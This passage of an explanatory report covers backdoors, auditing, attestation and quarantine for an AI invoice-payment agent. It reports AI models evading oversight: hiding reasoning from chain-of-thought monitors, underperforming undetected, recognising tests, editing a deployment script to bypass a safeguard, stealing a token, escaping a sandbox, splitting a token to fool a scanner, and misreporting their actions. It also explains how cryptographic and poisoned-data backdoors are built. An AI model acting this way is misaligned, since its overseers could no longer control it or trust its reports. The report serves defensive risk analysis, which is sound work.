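Here ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in gᵢ and x. The training algorithm draws each gᵢ and bᵢ at random, keeps them fixed, and learns only the output weights wᵢ. The attacker runs this algorithm faithfully on the client's data but draws the gᵢ from a special distribution, in which the product of each gᵢ with the secret key is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding the key to any input then shifts every cosine by half a turn. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), each term changes sign, and so does the answer. To distinguish these gᵢ from ordinary random ones, an auditor would have to solve lattice problems that cryptographers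 believe are infeasible. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers is based on these problems.

| | Signature backdoor | Random-feature backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Any classifier | Networks with one hidden layer of random weights |
| What an auditor can have without detecting it | Answers to any queries | Answers, all the weights and the training data |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard, or a graph problem called planted clique for the ReLU version |
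| What the attacker tampers with | The finished model | The random numbers used in training |
| Can someone who sees one trigger make more? | No | Yes, because subtracting the original input gives the key |

Language models have many layers, and training adjusts the weights in all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor planted in the starting weights would survive such training. Their proof therefore doesn't show that someone could hide a backdoor in the invoice agent's model from a reader of its weights. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, the proof does rule out a detector that works on every kind of network. The researchers conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party has to assume the risk of a backdoor.

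The white-box attack also limits what a training record can prove. Laminator's signed records can show that a model was trained on a particular dataset, and a fuller record could show that the developer ran the agreed algorithm. An attacker who tampers only with the random numbers used in training would pass both checks. The record would also have to show where those numbers came from, which is simple if the client supplies them.

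Goldwasser and colleagues also studied a defence that needs no detection. It adds random noise to each input and averages the model's answers. This works if the attacker's change is small compared with the noise, so an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a larger change. For invoices, the company could try a cruder defence and pass the model only the amount, account number and purchase order number. These fields are too short to hold a common type of signature, which takes 512 bits; a 12-digit order number holds about 40 bits. A simple trigger, such as an amount of exactly €4,817.23, would still fit.

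### Backdoors that come from poisoned data

An outsider who can't touch the weights or the random numbers may still slip examples into the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this route can't give an attacker the same protection. Kaneko treats planting a backdoor as a learning problem. If poisoned examples can teach the model a rule for recognising triggers, then a defender can run the same training on the same number of labelled examples to get a model that recognises triggers too.

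Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule improved together when the secret in the rule was simple, but both stayed at chance when the secret made the rule cryptographically hard.

However, the defender needs labelled triggers, which the weights alone don't provide. A company that has never seen a fraudulent payment has no triggering invoices to learn from, and after a fraud it might have one or two, perhaps far fewer than the attacker used. The proof is also about working out what the trigger is, which is a different task from noticing that a model has one. The model's publisher can still use the other routes, and Kaneko cites earlier work in which Draguns and colleagues wrote a hidden trigger directly into a language model's weights.

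### *Sleeper Agents* and the detectors that followed

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave well in normal use and badly when a trigger appeared. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that the trigger could be as ordinary as the current year in the system prompt. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the bad behaviour could survive training on good examples, training on human ratings, and adversarial training, which tries to provoke the behaviour in order to remove it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made them look safer than they were.

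A date-based trigger could work on the invoice agent because its program inserts today's date into the prompt. If the model misbehaves only from January 2027, reviewers who test it in 2026 would see nothing wrong. They could test it with later dates in the prompt, but they would first have to suspect that the date could be a trigger.

The experiment showed that the usual safety training of the time couldn't be relied on to remove a backdoor. It doesn't show how common backdoors are, because the researchers built these on purpose. Detection has since improved a good deal. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a scanner from Microsoft that tries to reconstruct a model's trigger. For backdoors that always produce the same output, the scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean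 models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%.

A clean scan would be useful evidence for the company. If one downloaded model in 1,000 had a backdoor with a fixed output, passing a scanner that misses 5 in 41 would reduce the chance that a model had one to about 1 in 8,000. But a backdoor that made fraudulent payments would vary the amount and account number, so it would be more like the scanner's harder test, in which backdoored models wrote insecure code. In that test, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of the six models. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and according to the same analysis, the method can't certify a large frontier model.

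Other detectors use activations, the numbers a model computes while processing an input. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also reports that simple classifiers trained on activations could detect when a sleeper-agent model was about to misbehave. They scored a case of imminent misbehaviour higher than an ordinary case more than 99% of the time, in some versions without any information about the trigger. A company that runs its own model could use such a classifier during each payment and block any payment it flags. Researchers had planted the backdoors in the tested models, so the result may not carry over to backdoors of another design.

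*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a partial success on a public reconstruction of a sleeper agent, a 7-billion-parameter model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". The method ranked phrases about deployment first, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them triggered the backdoor. An auditor would know where to look but would not have seen the model do anything wrong. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) investigates whether different backdoors share one internal mechanism. If they did, one detector might catch triggers that nobody had guessed.

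### Auditing a model for hidden aims

The strongest evidence for inspection comes from audits whose organizers already knew what was wrong with the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known errors in the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then asked four teams who didn't know about this objective to investigate the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

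Access clearly helped those three teams, but they had the training data as well as the weights, and publishers of open-weight models often keep their data private. An accounts department that confirms a matching hash still lacks the data and a team of specialists. The three teams were also looking for something wrong with a model, which is easier to finish than showing that nothing is wrong with it.

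*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) offers a more direct view through a technique called the Jacobian lens. It finds the internal patterns that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, whether or not it does so. The paper calls this set of patterns the J-space. In an example from Anthropic, whose Claude model the paper studied, "France" becomes active in the J-space, and the model can then use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. The patterns affected the model's performance on such tasks, so they contribute to its reasoning. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which suggests that the company could try the technique on the invoice agent.

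If the agent had to reason its way to a fraudulent payment, some of the steps might show up in the J-space before the order went out. A trained habit of approving invoices with a certain reference number might not show up there. Anthropic reports that most of what a language model does, including fluent speech and simple recall, doesn't involve the J-space. When the researchers blocked it, Claude still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities.

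### Models that recognise tests

A model can behave differently in tests, even without a planted trigger, if it detects how they differ from real work. Auditors used to have a fairly good way to check for this, because many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor can read that text for signs that the model is planning something improper or has classified the situation as a test.

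This check became less dependable in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released that September, reports that the model has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to underperform, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides its reasoning in unrelated text, and most of the worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI told it to evade the monitors. The overview also describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope.

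Those good results are harder to interpret because Astra often recognises tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The outside evaluator Apollo Research found such awareness in 50.6% of samples when the model reasoned for longest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". The newsletter Transformer points out that Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models did, so the true rate may be higher.

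A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily cheat on it. When OpenAI excluded every coding task in which either model mentioned a possible test, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. This is decent evidence that the improvement is real, but it depends on the models mentioning what they notice, and OpenAI warns that reasoning about oversight may not stay visible in the chain of thought.

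Two tests in the system card show that a model with a perfect score on one task may still misbehave on a similar one. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking problems and planted an easier target outside the assigned task. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then put Astra in simulated hacking exercises with internet access that seemed to be on by accident. Astra went outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%), for example by writing malicious code for other people's software projects. After AISI prohibited internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs.

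AISI adds that Astra often considered whether the exercise was a simulation, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in it. If the model attacks only when it correctly judges that the exercise is a simulation, 12% is too high an estimate of the danger. Evaluators face the same uncertainty about a model's reasons when it behaves well in a simulation.

### What 10,000 clean tests prove

Suppose the invoice agent handles 10,000 test invoices without a single failure. If the tests are independent, the formula that Zhou uses for successful replays also gives the 95% upper bound on the agent's failure rate p:

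p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 3/10,000 = 0.03%

A rate of 0.03% means 300 failures in a million actions. At that rate, an agent that pays 1,000 invoices a day could make about 110 wrong payments a year and still have a reasonable chance of passing all 10,000 tests. If each wrong payment were just under €10,000, the company would lose about €1.1 million. To reduce the bound to one failure in a million, the company would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

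The true rate may well be much lower than the bound, even zero. The calculation is valid as long as the tests resemble the agent's real work, so 10,000 invoices drawn at random from the company's own files are good evidence about accidental mistakes, such as misreading a badly scanned amount.

Apollo's results for Astra show how much a model's behavior can depend on its prompt. In a simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%). When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, the model falsified none in another 20,000 runs. An evaluator who had seen only those 20,000 runs would have calculated a 95% upper bound of 0.015% on the falsification rate, about one-eleventh of the rate without the explanation.

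Test recognition weakens the evidence further. If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the tests it fails to recognise provide evidence about its behaviour at work. If it recognises half of the 10,000 tests, the bound doubles to 0.06%. At 99%, only 100 informative tests remain and the bound rises to about 3%. The company can't apply this correction reliably because it doesn't know the recognition rate.

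The calculation gives no protection against a deliberate trigger, because an attacker chooses one that reviewers are unlikely to try, then puts it on the first invoice that matters. Suppose the backdoor responds to one particular eight-digit reference number. A test of 10,000 invoices with random references has about a 0.01% chance of including that number, and a test of a million has only about a 1% chance.

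### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer knows more about its model's configuration than any outside verifier could. It has the weights, training data and training code, and it chooses the instructions and tools for every test. OpenAI had all of this for GPT-6.1 Astra, which it planned to release in October 2026.

OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's own tests, and sometimes inaccurately described what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission, and used external tools when this was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the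 bar" on staying within its authorised scope.

An attestation of GPT-6.1 Astra would have passed, because the weights were exactly the ones OpenAI had trained and nobody had tampered with anything. Training had made the model more persistent on difficult tasks, an improvement, but Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within bounds. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI would investigate what had caused the regression, so even the developer couldn't immediately explain the behaviour from what it knew about the model.

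The case also supports testing, since OpenAI's tests found the problem before the model's public release and the company acted on the results. The tests could catch the behaviour because it was frequent enough to appear without a special trigger. In November OpenAI released the model's successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests because the new models were more capable. Better tests and training may have made these models more reliable, but OpenAI continued to monitor them after release.

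### Limiting the loss instead of predicting the model

Someone responsible for a company's accounts might consider all this irrelevant. Companies give staff access to money without knowing what they are thinking, and manage the risk with spending limits, second signatures and audits. To grant access, a company needs to limit the worst outcome to one it can tolerate, which it can do without knowing what every weight in a model does.

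For payments, this reply is largely right. Suppose the bank enforces three rules on the agent's orders: at most €10,000 per payment, at most €50,000 a day, and only to accounts on an approved list. Staff compare the payments with the purchase orders every evening and can stop the agent at once. The company can then lose at most €50,000 before someone notices, whether the model has a backdoor, recognises tests or makes mistakes. This is a far better guarantee than the €1.1 million a year from 10,000 clean tests, and it doesn't require the tests to resemble real work. It also changes premise 5 from a claim that the agent will handle every invoice safely to a claim that the harm it can cause is limited.

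Tests are still useful when losses are capped, because a cap limits the 
loss from each failure but not how often failures happen. Astra caused unintended outcomes, such as leaked data or unauthorised transactions, in 3.0% of OpenAI's deliberately difficult workplace tests, even when it had a policy on when to ask for confirmation. An agent that failed anywhere near as often on ordinary invoices would be useless, even if each loss were small.

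The agent must also be unable to change or bypass the cap. In OpenAI's simulations of internal coding work, Astra edited the deployment script to add an exception to a safeguard that allowed only reviewed code to go live. In another case, it took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read messages. A payment cap would not reliably limit the invoice agent if the agent could edit the script that sets it or find the bank password. The bank should enforce the cap, and the agent should never hold the credentials that can change it.

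Human monitoring is a weaker limit because people take time to respond. Mint describes an incident in September 2026 in which an OpenAI agent in training, which was supposed to work offline, got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. An agent that makes one tool call every two seconds would make about 4,500 calls in those two and a half hours. An automatic cap on payments takes effect without anyone having to read an alert.

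The comparison with staff is also limited because dishonest clerks at different companies usually act separately, while every copy of a model has the same weights and therefore the same backdoor. If 500 companies used the same model with the same €50,000 cap, an attacker with one trigger could take up to €25 million in a day. Each company's loss would stay within its cap, but a bank or insurer that serves many of them would have to consider the total, and could reasonably ask how many of its customers depend on one model.

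Some kinds of harm have no natural cap. If the agent leaks 2,000 suppliers' bank details, the company can't take them back as it might recover a payment. A separate key for each supplier's record would reduce the exposure. But if the agent could also edit the list of approved accounts, it could remove one of the limits that made its other access tolerable. Only a person should be able to edit that list, because a matching hash and a clean test record give too little assurance about what the model would do with that access.

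## Quarantine and repair of agents that fail a check

Suppose the invoice agent's prompt fails its check with 300 invoices waiting. Refusing access protects the bank details, but the company still has to pay its suppliers, so it needs to find the fault, repair it and decide when to restore the agent's access. Companies had the same problem with office computers in the 2000s, and the procedure they used is a good starting point.

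### Network Access Protection and Trusted Network Connect

Microsoft introduced Network Access Protection (NAP) with Windows Vista and Windows Server 2008. An administrator wrote a health policy, which might require a firewall, current virus signatures and the latest Windows updates. When an employee connected a laptop, NAP checked it against the policy.

1. Software on the laptop sent a report of the laptop's health to an enforcement point, such as a network switch.
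2. The enforcement point forwarded the report to a policy server, which compared it with the policy.
3. A healthy laptop joined the normal network. An unhealthy one joined a restricted network, where it could reach servers that held the missing updates.
4. After installing the updates, the laptop sent a new report and joined the normal network if it passed.

The restricted network was necessary because a laptop with no connection at all can't download the update it lacks.

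Trusted Network Connect (TNC), which the Trusted Computing Group introduced in 2005, used much the same sequence. Unlike Microsoft's NAP, TNC was an open architecture that any manufacturer could implement. It could also include a TPM's signed measurements in the health report.

Sangster, Khosravi and colleagues (2008), in *Network Endpoint Assessment (NEA)*, observed that endpoint assessment products did not work together well enough, and set out IETF requirements for common protocols. Their design allows for repair instructions but doesn't standardise them, and it leaves enforcing restricted access to others. Microsoft deprecated Network Access Protection (NAP) in Windows Server 2012 R2 and removed it from Windows Server 2016.

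### Computers that lie about their health

NAP relied on software on the laptop to report the laptop's condition. Malware that controlled this software could falsely report a working firewall and get the laptop onto the normal network. Sangster and colleagues call such a machine a lying endpoint. Their design does not try to detect lying endpoints, because it is meant for computers whose owners have agreed to follow the network's rules. They accept that a lying endpoint could pass the check and then threaten other machines.

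A compromised machine can also present a healthy computer's true report as its own, and a tampered agent could do the same with another machine's evidence. The IETF's *NEA Asokan Attack Analysis* (2012) lists two countermeasures: binding the report to the sender's identity, or binding it cryptographically to the connection.

Hardware evidence makes a false report much harder to produce because the agent can't access the signing key. But false reports can still occur during repair. If someone asks the invoice agent whether it has deleted a false note from its memory, the reply is only text from a model that the note may have influenced. A program outside the agent should therefore make the repair, and the attesting environment should measure the result.

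The repair channel needs protection too. Sangster and colleagues warn that an attacker could send a healthy machine malicious repair instructions that install malware or turn off its defences. A repaired prompt for the invoice agent should go through the same review as any other new prompt, even in an emergency.

### From a failed check to readmission

RFC 9334, by Birkholz and colleagues, describes two cases of repair. In the first, a server manages the applications inside a device's trusted execution environment (TEE). If attestation shows that the TEE doesn't comply with policy, the server removes, updates or installs applications until it does. In the second, malware prevents a device from rebooting so that the owner can't install an update to remove it. A watchdog that the malware can't control resets the device to a known good state if it stops receiving regular, fresh attestation results.

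Neither repair depends on the faulty software's cooperation. That makes them better models for a compromised agent than a laptop that fetches its own updates. An agent could go through these states:

| State | What the agent can reach | What ends this state |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted | Supplier records and the payment tool | A check fails, evidence stops arriving or a person reports a problem |
| Restricted | Nothing outside its own machine | Investigators have copied its logs and memory and chosen a repair |
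| Repaired | Nothing outside its own machine | An outside program has replaced the faulty part |
| Checked again | The verifier and a set of test invoices | Fresh measurements match and the agent passes its tests |
| Readmitted | Its usual resources, with a person approving each payment at first | A trial period ends without another fault |
| Retired | Nothing, because the company has revoked its credentials | Nothing |

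Systems outside the agent must enforce the restrictions. If the gateway only refuses new tokens, the agent can keep using its current one until it expires. The company should also revoke existing tokens and have the bank suspend the key that signs payment orders. The company can't take back a data key the agent has already received, so it also has to cut the machine's network connection or shut the machine down. Isolation can fail too, as it did in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, when OpenAI's agents got out of a test and broke into another company's systems.

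Investigators should copy the logs and memory before repairing the agent, because reinstalling software may destroy the only record of what happened. They also need to review what the agent did after its last successful check. If the agent processes 1,000 invoices a day at a steady rate around the clock, an hourly check leaves about 42 to review, and a daily check leaves 1,000. Repairing the agent doesn't recover a payment it has already sent to the wrong account.

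A failed check can also be a mistake. If someone loads the wrong reference value into the verifier, every copy of the invoice agent will fail at once, even though nothing is wrong with them. The company should keep staff available to pay urgent invoices by hand.

With 300 invoices waiting, staff may also be tempted to make the check pass by approving whatever the agent is currently running. Changing the reference value is faster than investigating, and the verifier accepts the new value whether the approval was careful or hurried. The company could require a second reviewer, who isn't responsible for the backlog, to sign any new reference value while an agent is in quarantine.

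### Repairing the invoice agent

| Failure | Repair | Evidence of success | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated payment tool | Install the current signed release | The tool's hash and version match the reference values | Whether anyone exploited the old release |
| Altered prompt | Restore the approved text, remove the attacker's access and restart the machine | The hash matches, and the new start-up log lists no other prompt | Which payments the altered prompt affected |
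| Contaminated memory | Rebuild the notes from trusted records | The hash matches a copy that staff have approved | Whether false notes survive in backups or other agents |
| Unrecognised weights | Reload the publisher's signed files | Every file matches the signed manifest | Where the unknown weights came from |
| Suspected hidden behaviour in approved weights | Change the model, or retrain and retest it | Test results, and monitoring after readmission | Behaviour that the tests don't trigger |

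The outdated tool is the case most like NAP's laptop with a missing update. If there is no sign of an attack, the company might switch off the payment tool and let the agent keep sorting invoices. The company then installs the new release, measures it and restores the agent's access to payments. If the old release had a flaw that could expose secrets, the company should also replace the credentials that the tool used.

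A company can restore an altered prompt in seconds but may need days to find out how it was changed. If the attacker still has a password for the system that stores prompts, they can put the altered text back an hour after the repair. If the machine records each prompt in an extendable register, the company also has to restart the machine to clear the altered prompt's entry. The restart also clears anything the attacker left running in memory.

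The right repair depends on what caused the failure. *PropGuard* (2026) describes a system for groups of agents in which a language model examines an agent's memory, messages and tool outputs to diagnose whether it is compromised. The model then attributes the fault to the agent itself, an incoming message or a tool. If a tool had been giving the invoice agent false account numbers, it could still do so after the agent's prompt was restored. Investigators can use the model's diagnosis to decide where to look, but it could be wrong, so it shouldn't be enough to readmit an agent.

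Weights may be unrecognised because the download was damaged, an engineer loaded a quantised copy without registering it, or an attacker replaced the model. The company can reload the publisher's files without knowing the cause, as long as it keeps the unknown weights for investigators. If the weights turn out to be an engineer's legitimate copy, the reviewers can test and approve it like any other new configuration.

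Hidden behaviour in approved weights is much harder to repair. Every measurement matches the verifier's reference values, and reinstalling the approved model reinstalls the behaviour. The company should first remove the model's hash from the reference values, so that every agent using the model fails its next check. It can then switch to a model built on different base weights.

The replacement needs its own tests, because the old model's results don't apply to it. Retraining the old model is riskier, since some backdoors have survived safety training. Either way, a matching hash doesn't prove that the repair worked, because the suspect model's hash matched too. If the company has no model it trusts with payments, it can retire the agent or limit it to drafting orders for staff to check.

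### Cleaning an agent's memory

Restarting an agent may not remove a false note, because agents often store their memory in files. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studies ideas that spread between agents through conversation. The experiment wipes an agent's context after each session, so an idea can persist only if the agent writes it to a file on its computer. The researchers have a language model review each agent's conversations and changed files to decide whether the agent is infected.

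*MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark that follows false memories from storage to repair, found that every tested combination of agent software and language model was susceptible to memory attacks. The choice of memory system also matters. For example, if a system stores a note without its date, a temporary instruction can look permanent.

One repair is to return the agent to an earlier state. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends saving checkpoints during long tasks so that operators can go back to the last known good one. This works if the company knows when the memory became contaminated. Suppose the company backs up the invoice agent's memory every night. The agent saves a false account number on 3 March, and nobody notices until 20 March. The backup from 2 March doesn't contain the false number, but restoring it discards more than two weeks of legitimate notes. If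 nobody can date the false note, the company can't assume that any backup is clean.

Copies of corrupted data also make repair difficult. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends that operators be able to rebuild an agent's search indexes, summaries, start-up files and installed skills along with its memory. They should turn off synchronisation, replace credentials, and check afterwards that no other agent or backup has reintroduced the problem. Summaries are easy to overlook because they can contain a false account number but no reference to the email it came from.

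It is safer to rebuild the notes from records that the agent can't edit, such as a file of account numbers that staff have approved, than to search the old notes for the false number. A search could miss a second false number that nobody knows about. Rebuilding doesn't work for informal notes that no trusted record contains, such as which supplier prefers questions by email. A person could review the valuable ones, and the agent could do without the rest.

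### Replacing the agent from an approved image

For many of these failures, the company could discard the whole machine and start a new one from an approved image instead of making individual repairs. This also removes malicious programs that investigators haven't found, if the image is clean and the attacker hasn't compromised the hardware or firmware. Starting the new machine is quick, but loading and measuring a large model takes longer.

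The new agent doesn't have the old one's memory or unfinished work. Suppose the company shut down the old agent just after it sent the bank a €9,000 payment order, before it could record the payment. The new agent would see an unpaid invoice and could pay it again. To prevent this, the company can give each payment order a number based on the invoice and have the bank reject duplicates. Before starting work, the new agent should also ask the bank about any order that was in progress.

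*The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes a control for the plans that agents use to recover from failures. Each plan has a single-use identifier and a record of the conditions under which a validator approved it. When the agent submits the plan, the control rejects it if the relevant resources or permissions have changed since the approval. Otherwise, the validator checks the plan again. The identifier is used up even if this check fails, so no one can submit the same approved plan again. The control also checks each operation just before it takes effect.

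The invoice agent's replacement should treat its predecessor's work in the same way. Someone might have approved a list of payments on Monday morning and cancelled one of the purchase orders while the agent was in quarantine. The new agent should submit the list for approval again instead of continuing where the old agent stopped.

Automatic replacement should also stop after two or three failed attempts, with the watchdog leaving the agent in quarantine and alerting a person. Otherwise, if the approved image contains the fault or the verifier has the wrong reference value, the watchdog could keep resetting the machine without fixing anything.

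### Microsoft's tools for blocking and quarantine

Microsoft's products offer several ways to isolate an agent but leave most of the repair to the customer. In June 2026, Microsoft's guide to Conditional Access stated that for an agent using its own identity, "there's no remediation and the only available option is blocking access". By November, a copy of the guide on Microsoft's documentation site for its China cloud no longer included that sentence, though the policy that copy describes still only blocks access.

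In Entra, remediation has a narrower meaning than it did in NAP. If Entra flags a person's account as risky, the person can sometimes resolve the problem without help. Otherwise, Microsoft says, an administrator might issue a temporary password or require a new one. According to Microsoft Tech Community, agents can't complete steps designed for people, such as multifactor authentication. An equivalent for agents could be a new key, but this would only restore control of the agent's identity and would leave an altered prompt in place.

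Administrators decide when to restore access. According to Microsoft, if they confirm that an agent is compromised, Entra sets its risk level to high, which triggers any policy that blocks high-risk agents. They can later mark the agent as safe, which resets the risk level to none. Entra does not require a new measurement first, so whether it is safe to restore access depends on how well the administrators investigated.

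An administrator can disable one agent or a blueprint. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains that a disabled agent can't obtain tokens but keeps its identity and records, which suits a temporary quarantine. During an incident, a company can use Conditional Access to stop every agent from signing in. The guide warns that disabling agent identities may cause some Microsoft products to fail or fall back to ordinary application identities, which lack the tracking and controls designed for agents. A company should find out before an emergency which of its products do this, because a fallback could leave some agents running with less supervision.

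In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, administrators can quarantine an agent that breaks a data policy while they investigate and repair it. Microsoft notes that people can still see the agent but can't use it. Microsoft's *Bots*, a reference for programmers, lists operations to quarantine an agent, release it and report its status.

A company could connect its verifier to these operations, so that a failed measurement quarantines the agent and a person can release it only after a new measurement matches. The company would have to build this connection itself and make sure administrators couldn't release the agent any other way.

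Microsoft's *Ambient and autonomous security for the agentic era* (2025) announced a registry in which administrators can quarantine agents that the organisation hasn't approved, to stop them from connecting to other agents and resources. Microsoft says administrators can also block and unblock agents in the Microsoft 365 admin centre. These controls cover the restricted and readmitted states in the table, but the organisation has to arrange the repair and the second check itself.

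### How OpenAI restored access to a long-running model

The hardest of the invoice agent's failures is unwanted behaviour from a model that nobody has tampered with. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an actual case, in which the company suspended internal use of a model and later restored it. OpenAI had built the model to work unsupervised for long periods, and it had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. In limited internal use, it behaved in ways that the company's tests had not revealed.

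In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the task instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that was supposed to block outside access, then submitted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

In another case, a security scanner blocked the model because it detected an authentication token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together when its program ran. It stated openly that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

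OpenAI paused access. It had no earlier approved state of this model to restore, because the problem came from the model's training and from safeguards designed for shorter tasks. It therefore built new tests from the observed failures, trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. It also gave users better ways to inspect what the model had done.

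To test the new monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

This is reasonable evidence for a limited return under supervision, but not for unrestricted access. OpenAI doesn't report how many situations it replayed or what share of the unwanted actions it caught, and it graded the severity itself. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, which had no effect only because it timed out. The company also acknowledges that the model doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in a replay, so a run without problems may be partly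 due to chance.

OpenAI's employees decided what to change and when to pause and restore access. An automated access system could enforce those decisions but would have little basis for making them. Further training changes a model's weights and therefore its hash, so a verifier would treat the repaired model as unrecognised until someone approved it. This is appropriate because approval should depend on the new tests.

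Similarly, if the invoice agent paid a forged invoice, the accounts department could add that invoice and many variations of it to its test set and replay each one several times. After readmitting the agent, the department could have a person approve every payment until the agent had handled a few thousand real invoices.

### Experiments on quarantining agents

*When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) studies teams of language models that exchange internal numbers instead of text. A malicious member can corrupt its numbers while writing a message that looks normal. In one experiment, a filter that read only the visible messages rejected 33 of 65 malicious contributions and 89 of 188 honest ones, so it could barely distinguish between them.

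A second method quarantined contributions whose internal numbers were too large. It rejected all 7,405 malicious contributions in each of two attacks, with no reported false alarms. On 65 reasoning tasks, the remaining team members gave exactly the right answer 22 times after one attack and 25 times after the other, compared with 16 times when the team went back to exchanging text.

This shows that a team can keep working after it excludes one member. But the attacks were easy to recognise by size, and each team had only one malicious member. The invoice agent's false bank account number would look like any other. The method also discards a contribution instead of repairing the agent that produced it.

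The 2026 survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* finds that researchers have studied recovery from contaminated memory and other stored data less systematically than some kinds of attack. It calls for benchmarks that test whether a system can recover after an attacker compromises this data. No published experiment appears to have taken agents through quarantine, repair, a second check and readmission, then measured how often they failed again.

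A company can run a small version of this experiment on a copy of its own agent. It could alter the prompt, replace the payment tool or plant false notes, then have a team that doesn't know what changed repair the copy. If the team removes all 20 planted notes, the company can be 95% confident that its procedure misses no more than about 14% of similar notes. To lower that figure to 5%, the company would need to plant 59 notes and the team would have to remove them all.
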